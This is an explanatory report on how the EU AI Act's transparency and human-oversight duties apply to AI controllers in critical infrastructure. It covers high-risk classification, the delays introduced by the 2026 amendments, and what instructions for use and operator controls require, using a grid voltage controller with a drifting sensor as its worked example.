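# EU AI Act transparency and human-oversight duties for AI in critical infrastructure

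## The law, the people it binds and the dates

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and sets many requirements for those it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include some that help run electricity, gas, water and heating networks, road traffic and digital infrastructure. The requirements that matter most to people who work alongside a high-risk system are Article 13, which is meant to ensure that the company using the system can understand its output and knows its limits, and Article 14, which is meant to ensure that people can monitor the system while it runs and can override or stop it.

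### A failing controller on a regional grid

A company that runs a regional electricity grid might use software trained on past measurements to control the voltage. The voltage must stay within a permitted band, typically within ten per cent of its nominal value, but it changes constantly as clouds pass over solar parks and factories start and stop. Every minute or so, the software reads several hundred sensors, adjusts transformers and changes the settings of the solar parks. If a sensor at one substation drifts and begins to read low, and the training data included no drifting sensors, the software could treat the low reading as a real drop and raise the voltage across a district where it was already high enough.

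The operator, the person on shift in the control room, first has to notice that something is wrong. This is hard because the faulty reading is now climbing back towards normal on the screen, so the software appears to be fixing a problem. Only the neighbouring sensors, whose readings are rising towards their limit, suggest otherwise. The operator then has to tell whether the cause is a bad sensor, a bad controller or a real disturbance on the grid, since each calls for a different response. Finally, the operator has to stop the software, and something else has to hold the voltage once it has stopped.

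Most voltage controllers follow a rule written by an engineer. An ordinary transformer controller compares the measured voltage with a target. If the gap exceeds a set tolerance for longer than a set delay, the controller moves the transformer one step to narrow it. Anyone with the manual can predict what the controller will do next, and any other behaviour is a fault.

The software in the example is a learned controller, which turns measurements into settings using a rule derived from data or trial and error. The rule can be written as u = f(x; θ), where x is the list of measurements, u is the list of settings, and θ is a long list of numbers, often many thousands. A training program adjusts θ until the results score well, either against historical records or in a simulated grid, where the score might fall for each voltage outside the band and rise for each reduction in energy losses. Engineers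 choose the measurements, the scoring and the simulator, but they do not write the rule, and they could learn very little from reading θ about how the controller will behave in conditions that the training left out. A learned controller can therefore do the wrong thing even when it works as trained and no part of it is broken.

This opacity is one of the reasons for the law. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system took a particular action. Its examples are a job application and a claim for public benefits, where the harm is unfair treatment and the person affected can usually contest the outcome later. A grid operator faces the same difficulty but has far less time to resolve it.

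Control rooms run round the clock. Screens show measurements, updated every few seconds, as diagrams, trends and alarms. Operators open and close switches remotely, change settings, direct repair crews and telephone their counterparts at neighbouring networks. They do relatively little of the moment-to-moment control, because protective relays automatically cut off short circuits in a fraction of a second and automatic controllers make the routine adjustments. Operators supervise this equipment, with long uneventful periods, and step in when it cannot cope.

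People doing this kind of work are prone to automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. It is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output or actions. An operator may overlook a problem because no alarm sounded, or follow the system even though other instruments contradict it. The drifting sensor could easily lead to both mistakes, especially if the controller has been right every day for a year.

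### A product-safety law

The AI Act takes its system of compliance and enforcement from the European rules on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer has to show that a lift meets the safety requirements before selling it, put the CE marking on it and supply instructions. Public authorities then check products on the market and can have dangerous ones withdrawn. The AI Act's definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include the same elements: conformity assessment, CE marking, instructions for use, market surveillance, withdrawal and recall.

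The Act grew out of product law, which deals mainly with a product and its maker, and mainly before anyone uses the product. Product law can determine whether a system has a stop function and whether the manual describes it. Whether a tired control-room operator would use that function in time also depends on staffing, training, screen layout and the company's habits, which the Act addresses less directly, through duties on the company using the system.

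The Act's requirements depend on a system's risk class, of which the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguish four. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet requirements that include risk management, data, logging and human oversight. Systems with a transparency risk, such as chatbots, are subject to lighter duties of disclosure. All other systems have no class-specific duties, and an estimate from the time of the original proposal put these at 85 per cent of AI systems.

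An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas. One of these is critical infrastructure, where only safety components count. These are roughly components meant to prevent harm to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

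The legal definition of an AI system also covers more than learned controllers. It requires inference, meaning that the system works out from its input how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. In its answers, the Commission includes both machine learning and methods that reason from knowledge encoded by human experts, such as expert systems and some search and optimisation methods. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a voltage controller whose numbers θ stay fixed after training can still fall under the Act.

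### Provider and deployer

The Act divides most of the work between two parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Both definitions survived the 2026 amendments unchanged, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, an annotated copy of the amended text, makes easy to check. (The same article uses "operator" for providers, deployers, importers and other businesses. In a control room the word means the person at the desk, who is neither provider nor deployer.)

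In the simplest case, a grid company buys its voltage controller from a software firm. The software firm, as provider, is responsible for the controller's design and instructions, while the grid company, as deployer, must use the controller properly and have competent people supervise it.

If the grid company's own engineers build the controller instead, and the company runs it under its own name, the company is both provider and deployer. It counts as a provider even though it sells nothing, because "putting into service" includes supply "for own use". The same applies if a contractor builds the system and it goes into service under the grid company's name, because a provider may also be someone who has a system developed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), an organisation with several roles has to work through the questions once for each role.

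When a grid company develops its controller in-house, the operator may be able to ask the people who trained it directly about how it works. But the company then both writes and reads the instructions for use, with no independent supplier and no outside customer to insist that they be clear.

A grid company can easily slip into a third arrangement by buying general optimisation software, which is not high-risk, and adapting it to control voltage in a way that makes it high-risk. Under Article 25, the company then becomes the provider of the adapted system, and the original supplier ceases to be one. Under the 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out article by article, the original supplier must still provide technical documentation, targeted access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". An operator would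 want that last item when a controller malfunctions. But the supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the supplier's documentation may therefore be enough to leave the grid company responsible for a controller whose weaknesses it has to discover for itself.

### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these main dates after the 2026 amendments:

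| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including disclosure duties for chatbots and synthetic content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products regulated under Annex I |

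Infrastructure was originally in the third row, so Articles 13 and 14 would have applied to it from 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed that date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027.

The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025. By then, member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the technical standards were also late (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Commission originally wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it had confirmed that enough standards and other supporting tools were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

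The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the deadline. It is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. In the recitals, the legislators attributed the change to the late arrival of standards, common specifications and alternative guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs without justification.

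Both the harmonised standards and the Commission's guidelines were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The Commission had to give companies guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems are high-risk. The law firm Arendt notes that the Commission put drafts out for consultation on 19 May and closed the consultation on 23 July, the day before the Omnibus was published.

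Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that the extra time will do much good. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, so she is unlikely to want stricter oversight duties. But her description is mostly accurate for the control room. The amendments skip from Article 11 to Article 17, leaving the wording of Articles 13 (transparency) and 14 (human oversight) unchanged. A new power lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 where other product law gives equivalent protection, but only for AI that is high-risk by the product route. It does not cover infrastructure uses, which are classified as high-risk by the other route.

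The dates have not changed since July. The European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, still lists 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses.

Until then, infrastructure companies have some obligations, but few would help with the drifting sensor. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a report for the energy trade, says the prohibitions and the AI literacy duty already apply to network companies, as do energy law, technical safety requirements and the EU directives on cybersecurity and on the resilience of critical entities. The literacy duty bears most directly on control-room staff, and the Omnibus softened it. Companies once had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they must only take measures to support its development and need not guarantee that any individual reaches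 a specific level.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No infrastructure company has yet had to run a controller under Articles 13 and 14, and no authority has had to judge whether one complied, so nobody can yet compare control rooms before and after the duties took effect. Even after December 2027, direct evidence may come slowly, because controllers already on the market can stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. The Act's reporting system will also miss much of the most useful evidence because it covers only serious incidents. For infrastructure, these include "a serious and irreversible disruption", as well as deaths, serious injury and serious damage to property or the environment. An operator who notices a faulty sensor and switches the controller off in time prevents all of these, so successful interventions may never appear in the statistics.

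Any answer therefore has to rely on evidence gathered for other purposes. The legal texts and standards establish what a provider must build and document, but not how an operator will behave. Control engineers can determine how fast a fault develops and what state the network can safely stay in after the controller stops. Psychologists have measured how often people supervising automation miss a failure and how much an explanation helps them, but usually in a simplified task. Investigators of blackouts and other infrastructure failures have reconstructed what real operators saw and did under pressure, but mostly in systems that used conventional software. The record of learned controllers already in service comes closest to the case of the regional grid, but nobody has yet had to build those systems to the requirements of Articles 13 and 14.

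## Which infrastructure controllers count as high-risk

Articles 13 and 14 help the operator of the regional grid only if the voltage controller is a high-risk AI system. For infrastructure, that depends on point 2 of Annex III, which covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A controller that runs part of a grid must therefore also be a safety component to qualify, and lawyers can interpret that term to include or exclude the voltage controller.

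The most detailed guide to the term is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But as the compliance vendor Secure Privacy notes in *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, market surveillance authorities will start from them, so a company that departs from them will need to document its reasons. The guidelines were still a draft when the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) wrote about them on 30 July. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

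### The test, step by step

The provider classifies its own system before marketing it or putting it into service, and the authorities can check the classification. The provider starts from the system's intended purpose, which the instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documentation together determine. If a software firm's brochure shows its software controlling a grid, the European Commission would treat grid control as an intended use, even if the firm's terms of service rule out that use.

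The provider must then decide whether the system is a safety component. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. A smoke detector qualifies on the first ground, and a burner control on the second, because its function is to produce heat but a malfunction can cause an explosion.

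Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, adds a description of safety components that applies only to infrastructure. These are systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure's physical integrity, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. The recital's examples are fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres and water-pressure monitoring.

In the draft guidelines, the European Commission builds on this description. It would count an infrastructure AI system as a safety component only if the provider intends it to do at least one of six things:

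- detect situations that could lead directly to physical harm, such as abnormal behaviour in a plant;
- detect a need for maintenance or inspection that would be dangerous to miss;
- prevent harm, for example by blocking a start-up when something looks abnormal;
- control or limit harm, for example by adjusting how part of the infrastructure behaves;
- lessen the consequences of harm, for example by triggering a safe stop;
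- control or supervise another system that has a safety function.

Only injury to people and physical damage to property count as harm. For most of the six infrastructure types, the system must also work by protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity. This is narrower than Recital 55, under which directly protecting people or property is enough. Systems that only inform, support, organise or optimise are not covered.

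The Commission also wants providers to take account of any backup that could prevent the harm. This fits awkwardly with recital 55, under which a controller that the grid needs in order to run is not a safety component. Under the guidelines, a controller with a good backup may not be one either. That leaves devices that the grid could run without but that have no backup for the protection they provide. The Commission does not specify how fast or reliable a backup must be, or whether anyone must have tested it against the fault in question.

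For an infrastructure system to count as high-risk, the Commission would also require that its user be a critical entity, meaning an organisation that a member state has identified under the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive. It bases this condition on Article 3(62) of the Act, which borrows the Directive's definition of critical infrastructure. But that definition covers any asset, network or system that is necessary for an essential service, whether or not a government has identified its owner. The condition is therefore the Commission's interpretation, and a court could reject it. The condition would save small utilities a good deal of paperwork, but it would also make the same voltage controller high-risk at one grid company and not at its neighbour, even though a drifting sensor would cause the same errors at both.

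The supplier may not know which of the two companies is a critical entity, because that status can be confidential. The Commission replies that a critical entity can demand a compliant system in its tender without explaining why, and that suppliers can choose to build to the high-risk standard for all customers, but neither step is mandatory.

Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. The status is often confidential, so outsiders cannot easily count these companies or check whether a particular one is included. Under the Commission's interpretation, if a state misses the deadline, its infrastructure companies remain outside these rules until it identifies its critical entities.

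Recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the infrastructure category. The Commission also excludes the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations, which have their own treaties and laws, though it might include a station's ordinary electrical equipment. The oil and hydrogen sectors are excluded too, because the Directive lists them separately from gas and electricity. Converting a pipeline from natural gas to hydrogen would therefore seem to remove its controller from the category, even if the software stayed the same. Any of these systems could still be high-risk by the product route.

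Finally, a provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system does no more than one of these tasks:

- carry out a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a completed human activity;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment.

The legislators evidently intended the exemption for paperwork, since their examples include sorting documents, spotting duplicates and finding anomalies in a teacher's grading. Software that operates transformers does none of these things. The Commission does not consider a tool that advises an operator preparatory if it makes a specific recommendation. When modules work together, the Commission would also assess them as a single system, so a provider could not qualify for the exemption by splitting a controller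 into a forecaster, an optimiser and a program that sends the commands. Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, but those that claim it must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

### One definition, two readings

"Safety component" can be read broadly to cover any controller whose failure would endanger people, or narrowly to cover only protective devices. The narrow reading excludes the controller that runs the plant, because its purpose is to keep the plant working and the plant cannot operate without it.

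For products, the European Commission adopts the wide reading, under which meeting either half of Article 3(14) is enough. One of its examples is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure of the system could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. The Commission applies the same reasoning to software that times the closing of lift doors, keeps a car in its lane or aims chemical sprays on a farm. Failure includes wrong outputs, delays, loss of function and gradual drift. The danger must be more than theoretical, and discomfort or a higher heating bill does not count.

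For infrastructure, the Commission adopts the narrow reading. It wants AI systems assessed "primarily in the light of the protective function" they serve, and none of the six functions it lists covers a system merely because its errors would be dangerous. An AI system that tunes the burner in a household boiler could therefore be high-risk, while one that tunes the burners in a plant heating a city might not be, unless a product law covered the plant's boilers.

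Several reasons support treating infrastructure differently. The legislators wrote recital 55 specifically for it, and they presumably chose deliberately to describe safety components as things the infrastructure can function without. Annex III is also limited to safety components, but almost any controller on a grid or water network could hurt someone if it failed badly enough, so the wide reading could cover most control software, including much that sits behind relays and valves that already prevent the worst accidents.

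The wide reading has a limit, which weakens that last worry. If independent relays would catch every dangerous command a voltage controller could send, the controller's failure would not endanger anyone, and it would not be a safety component on either reading. An engineer would have to show this by tracing what happens when the controller fails. On the narrow reading, the provider can largely decide the matter by describing the product as a tool for reducing losses. The Commission acknowledges this difference in its chapter on products, where it rates the provider's control over the outcome as high for the safety function and lower for the failure test.

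The wording of the Act also favours the wide reading. Article 3(14) contains both alternatives and makes no exception for infrastructure. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles but does not let them override the articles' wording. Recital 55 itself justifies the infrastructure category by the danger to life and health if these systems fail, and the European Commission gives the same justification on its *AI Act* page. That justification is only modest support for the wide reading, since it explains why the category exists, not which systems belong in it.

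### What the 2026 amendment settles

The Digital Omnibus on AI, dated seven weeks after the draft guidelines, kept both alternatives in the definition and changed it only by explaining what a safety function is. A component now has one if its intended purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. The European Union's legislators argue in recital 7 of the Omnibus that the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. They add that a system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience.

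The legislators also added two paragraphs to Article 6, without which providers of optimising controllers would have had a strong case that their systems were not high-risk. Under paragraph 1a, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation and similar functions are not safety components. Under paragraph 1b, AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" are safety components even if paragraph 1a would otherwise exclude them. Paragraph 1a applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", not only for products, and paragraph 1b presumably has the same scope because it is an exception to paragraph 1a.

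Under the amendment, therefore, optimisation is not a safety function, but an optimiser can still be a safety component because of the consequences of its failure. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general exclusion of optimisation in infrastructure. In the final guidelines, the Commission will have to change that exclusion or explain why paragraph 1b should apply only to products.

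A company could still argue that its controller is not high-risk. Recital 55 remains unamended, and Article 3(14) still refers to a component "of a product or of an AI system", while an electricity grid is neither. But that wording applies to both halves of the definition, so read literally it would also exclude the fire alarm and the pressure monitor, and nobody proposes excluding those.

The Act is less clear about controllers that could damage only equipment. Article 3(14) covers the safety of "persons or property", but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. If a controller is used only for optimisation and could wreck a transformer without putting anyone at risk, it might meet the definition in Article 3(14) and still be excluded by paragraph 1a.

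Blackouts are similarly difficult to classify because losing power can kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home, but the harm comes from the loss of a service rather than from an explosion or a shock. The Commission requires a direct link between the AI system and physical harm. However, the word "directly" comes from recital 55 and is not in the amended definition, so a court could give more weight to the consequences of a blackout than the Commission does.

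On balance, the text now supports the wide reading better than the narrow one. But a provider that follows the narrow reading can cite a detailed Commission document, and an authority may be reluctant to overrule that provider until a court, or the Commission in its final guidelines, rejects the narrow reading.

### The Commission's examples

The Commission illustrates its approach with lists of systems inside and outside the high-risk category. These are the main ones for infrastructure:

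| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres | Network optimisation; prediction of network load |
| Road traffic | Adaptive traffic lights; recognition of heavy objects on weak bridges; live translation for transport staff | Traffic-flow analysis; predictive maintenance |
| Water | Pressure sensing; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
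| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance of pipelines |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots in heating plants |
| Electricity | Perimeter surveillance; anomaly detection that supports decisions on critical functions | Demand forecasts; outage warnings; anomaly detection for an operator to check; forecasts of grid imbalance |

Nearly all the examples for electricity, gas, water and heating are sensors, forecasts or warnings, and none is a controller that sets voltages, opens valves or runs pumps. A company that wants to classify a learned controller therefore has to reason from the road-traffic examples or from systems that only monitor.

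The anomaly detectors are the most confusing pair. The Commission treats a system that detects anomalies in data patterns from a running grid as high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. But it excludes a system that detects anomalies in the same kind of data from the high-risk category, because a human operator checks the anomalies and the system merely enriches the operator's decision. Timing does not fully separate the two, because the Commission introduces the excluded system as a source of ideas for future improvements but also covers detection during operation in its explanation. During operation, both systems would show an operator a warning and leave the decision to the operator.

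The same reasoning conflicts with the Commission's general rule on human involvement. The Commission writes that a human check has no effect on whether an Annex III use is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for, and that it can matter only when a provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption. Yet in the electricity examples, the presence of an operator helps determine whether the system has a safety function. This inconsistency is unfortunate because Article 14 exists to make human oversight effective, and a company should not be able to avoid it by citing the presence of the person who is supposed to provide that oversight.

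The outage-warning example is also weak because its reasoning covers only false alarms. The Commission argues that wrongly predicting an outage does not cause one, but a missed warning is more dangerous, particularly if operators have come to assume that no warning means no problem. The Commission's chapter on products expressly counts false negatives as failures.

The list of six safety functions includes detection and maintenance. But the Commission excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can detect problems but not act on them, and it excludes predictive maintenance of roads because the road system can function without it. It applies the opposite logic to the heavy-object detector on bridges, treating the fact that the bridge can be managed without the detector as a reason to consider it an additional safety component, "comparable to an emergency button". Live translation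 for transport staff is high-risk because it helps control centres communicate with drivers, although this is very different from protecting physical integrity.

The Commission's traffic-light examples are more informative about controllers. It counts as high-risk both software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights and a more elaborate system that gives priority to certain road users. It notes that a malfunction of the priority system could cause gridlock, delay ambulances and make accidents at junctions more likely. This reasoning relies on the consequences of failure, a test that is missing from the six functions. The main advantage the Commission gives for prioritising road users is smoother traffic, so the system optimises traffic flow as well as protecting safety.

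The Commission does not count forecasts of grid imbalance (the gap between electricity supply and demand) as high-risk. It accepts that an error could affect grid stability but sees no direct link to harm. A forecast affects the grid only through traders, schedules and dispatch decisions, and people or other software may catch an error along the way. By contrast, traffic lights immediately change what drivers do. If that is the distinction, a voltage controller belongs with traffic lights in the high-risk category, because its commands go straight to the transformers.

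### Four test cases

The voltage-control software on the regional grid infers its settings from measurements and helps to supply electricity, so it passes the first part of the test. If the grid company is not a critical entity, the Commission would treat the software as not high-risk. If the company is a critical entity, the narrow reading still suggests that the software is not high-risk, because the provider sells it to keep voltage within its band and reduce losses, and the grid cannot work without some form of voltage control. The provider could change that result by advertising protection against dangerous overvoltage, which would be a safety function.

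On the wide reading, the controller's classification depends on whether the drifting sensor could lead to danger. Voltage that stays too high can damage appliances and start fires. If overvoltage protection would reliably disconnect the solar parks or the affected lines first, the provider could argue that no real danger remains. That argument would fail if the protection relied on the same faulty reading as the controller. Under the amended Article 6, the controller is probably high-risk unless the provider can show that independent protection covers such faults.

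An outage-warning tool that predicts failures and alerts the control room matches one of the Commission's excluded examples almost exactly. It would probably not be high-risk under the amended definition either, as long as control-room staff have other ways of spotting trouble. This could change if the company removed older alarms or cut staff because the tool worked well. A missed warning might then endanger people, even though the software had not changed since the provider classified it. The provider cannot easily foresee this, and the company would be relying on a tool that need not meet Articles 13 and 14.

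**A traffic-signal controller.** A learned controller that changes the lights at city junctions is the clearest case of the four. The Commission names this use as high-risk, and conflicting green lights could kill someone. Signal equipment normally has a separate monitor that prevents conflicting greens and switches the junction to a safe mode. Under the Commission's rule on backups, that monitor ought to count against high-risk status, but the Commission does not mention one in its example. Even with a monitor, the controller could cause gridlock or delay an ambulance. Its status remains uncertain because the Commission would not class it as high-risk if the member state has not identified the city's road authority, or the company that runs the signals, as a critical entity.

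**A data-centre cooling controller** adjusts fans, pumps and chillers to save electricity. The data centre cannot run for long without cooling, so the controller is not a safety component in the sense of recital 55. The Commission also excludes optimisation in digital infrastructure. If the controller failed, the servers would overheat, but they would usually shut themselves down before suffering lasting damage. The main effect would be the loss of the services they hosted. That could be serious for a hospital using them, but the Commission would regard the harm as too indirect. Even on the wide reading, the controller is probably outside the high-risk category unless its failure could start a fire, injure staff or destroy equipment. If only equipment were at risk, the difference between Article 3(14) and paragraph 1b would matter.

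### Controllers already in use

Article 111(2) exempts even clearly high-risk controllers if they were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The Omnibus postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, so companies have longer to introduce exempt controllers.

According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption applies to a type and model, not just to individual installations. If a supplier lawfully sells one voltage controller in November 2027, it can keep selling identical ones after the deadline with no additional obligations or certification. The exemption would therefore still cover an identical controller that a grid company bought in 2030.

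Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. This deadline would apply to a traffic-signal controller made for a city's road authority. It would not apply to a voltage controller made for a private grid company, which could remain exempt until its design changed significantly.

It is also unclear what counts as a design change for a learned controller. A company might retrain its voltage controller every year as new solar parks connect to the grid. The program, inputs and permitted commands stay the same, but the numbers θ change, which changes the controller's behaviour. Under Article 111(2), only "significant changes" in design end the exemption, while recital 39 allows continued sales of the same model only if its design "remains unchanged". Neither passage mentions retraining. A provider could argue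 that updating θ is ordinary maintenance, and an authority could reply that the values of θ are the controller's design.

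## What Articles 13 and 14 require, item by item

If the voltage controller on the regional grid is high-risk and reaches the market too late to be exempt, its provider must comply with Articles 13 and 14. The grid company has separate duties under Article 26.

### What the company must be able to understand

Article 13 opens with a general requirement that the provider make the system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 13* page). How much transparency is sufficient depends on the duties the Act gives both parties. For example, the grid company has to monitor the controller and suspend it if it becomes dangerous, so the controller must be transparent enough for the company to do both.

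The standard applies to the output, which for the voltage controller is the list of settings u. An operator can interpret a setting without following the rule behind it. It may be enough to know that a command will raise the voltage at one substation by about 1.5 per cent, and that three such commands in ten minutes would be odd on a calm night. A recital on transparency, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, goes a little further, calling for deployers to understand how the system works and its strengths and limitations. A clear account of the inputs, training and known weaknesses would probably meet that too, even if nobody could trace a particular command back through θ.

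The compulsory instructions suggest that Article 13 does not require an inherently interpretable model, meaning one whose rule a person can read and follow, such as the tolerance and delay of an ordinary transformer controller. The provider must describe the system's technical capability to explain its output and include information that helps deployers interpret that output, but in both cases only "where applicable". That qualifier implies that some lawful systems cannot explain their output.

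The general standard has no such qualifier, though. If neither the screen nor the instructions let the company tell a reasonable command from a wrong one, the controller arguably fails Article 13, however complete its paperwork. A provider with an opaque model could mark readings outside the training range, or show the predicted voltage after each command next to the measured one. It could also run an engineer's rule in parallel and show where the rule and the model disagree. That wouldn't help with the drifting sensor, because the rule would use the same low reading and agree with the model. Comparing predicted and measured voltages would be more helpful, since the voltages at neighbouring substations would be higher than predicted.

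### The instructions for use at 3 a.m.

The instructions for use must be concise, complete, correct and clear, as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Instructions for a controller with several hundred inputs are hard to make both concise and complete, and Article 13 has no rule on which takes priority. For an operator responding to a voltage alarm, the instructions could be anything from a formality to real help. The table gives invented entries, with invented figures, for each item in Article 13(3).

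| Item | Thin entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Provider's identity and contact details | Company name, office address, general email | A number that an engineer with access to the controller's logs answers at night |
| (b)(i) Intended purpose | "Optimises voltage in distribution networks." | "Keeps voltage within 10 per cent of nominal in the normal network layout. Switch off before restoring supply after a blackout." |
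| (b)(ii) Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what affects them | "Voltage stays in band 99.8 per cent of the time." | "99.8 per cent with all sensors healthy; 91 per cent in a district where one sensor reads 3 per cent low. We have not tested two faulty sensors at once." |
| (b)(iii) Circumstances that may lead to risks | "Poor data quality may affect performance." | "If a sensor drifts low, the controller raises the whole district. Sign: one reading recovers while its neighbours climb. Switch the district to manual." |
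| (b)(iv) Capability to explain output | "Not applicable." | "Press WHY to see the five readings that most affected a command. This does not show whether those readings are true." |
| (b)(v) Performance for particular groups of people | "Not applicable." | "Not applicable." |
| (b)(vi) Input and training data | "Trained on historical network data." | "Trained on 2023 to 2025. No drifting sensors and no load above 410 megawatts. Readings outside this range turn amber." |
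| (b)(vii) Help with interpreting output | "Outputs are setpoints." | "T4 +1 raises substation 4 by about 1.5 per cent. Three raises in ten minutes on a calm night: check the sensors." |
| (c) Changes planned in advance | "The model receives periodic updates." | "We load new values every March. If behaviour changes, check the version number at top left; PREVIOUS restores the old one." |
| (d) Human oversight measures | "A qualified person must supervise the system." | "STOP blocks all commands within five seconds. Transformers hold position, then their ordinary controllers take over. Solar parks keep their last setting until you change it." |
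| (e) Hardware, lifetime and maintenance | "Maintain regularly." | "Calibrate sensors yearly. If the server is slow, commands arrive late and the clock turns red." |
| (f) Collecting, storing and reading logs | "The system stores logs in a standard format." | "LOG shows the last hour of readings, commands and overrides. Press KEEP before restarting." |

The entry on groups of people is blank in both columns because the controller acts on transformers, not people. Article 13 requires that entry, and the one on input and training data, only "when appropriate". Every provider must include the entries most useful during an overnight incident, which describe what could reduce the system's accuracy, what could lead to risks to health and safety, and what oversight measures exist.

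For those risks, the test is whether a circumstance is "known or foreseeable". The provider of the voltage controller never trained it on a drifting sensor, but grid engineers know that sensors drift, so the provider should have foreseen it. The entry on accuracy uses "known and foreseeable" instead. A strict reading would let a provider leave out a weakness that nobody has yet observed. The difference may just be loose drafting, but a provider could rely on it.

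It is uncertain whether the thin column would satisfy the law. "Poor data quality may affect performance" names a circumstance, but an authority could fairly reject it as neither complete nor clear. Article 13 sets no level of detail, and a vague warning costs the provider nothing and is never wrong. The useful entry on accuracy requires simulations with faulty sensors, but Article 13 obliges the provider to report the accuracy it has tested and does not itself prescribe which tests to run.

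Longer instructions can also burden the grid company, which has to follow them, so a provider can shift work to the company by writing more. For example, an instruction to compare every sensor with its neighbours once a minute would look thorough, but no one on a night shift could follow it. Article 14 gives some protection, because any measure the provider leaves to the deployer must be appropriate for the deployer to carry out.

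Article 13 is also satisfied, at least on its wording, if the company's engineers understand the instructions, even if they keep them in an office that is locked at night. The operator's own position depends on Article 14.

### What the operator must be able to do

The first paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This includes suitable interface tools, which in a control room means screens, alarms and controls. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, in particular risks that persist after the provider has met the other high-risk requirements. Oversight is therefore meant as a further layer of protection. For example, if software can compare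 neighbouring sensors and reject one that drifts, the provider should not rely on an operator to do it.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider might build in a stop control and leave the deployer to staff the control desk. A controller that adjusts transformer settings every minute without human approval is more autonomous than a tool that predicts outages, so it calls for stronger measures.

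Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers. The first is to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor it, including for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. For the voltage controller, a screen that showed only the faulty reading climbing back to normal would not be enough. The operator would also need to see the neighbouring readings, and preferably get an alarm when they diverge. Because only "relevant" capacities and limitations are covered, the provider can leave out details that an operator cannot use, such as the training algorithm.

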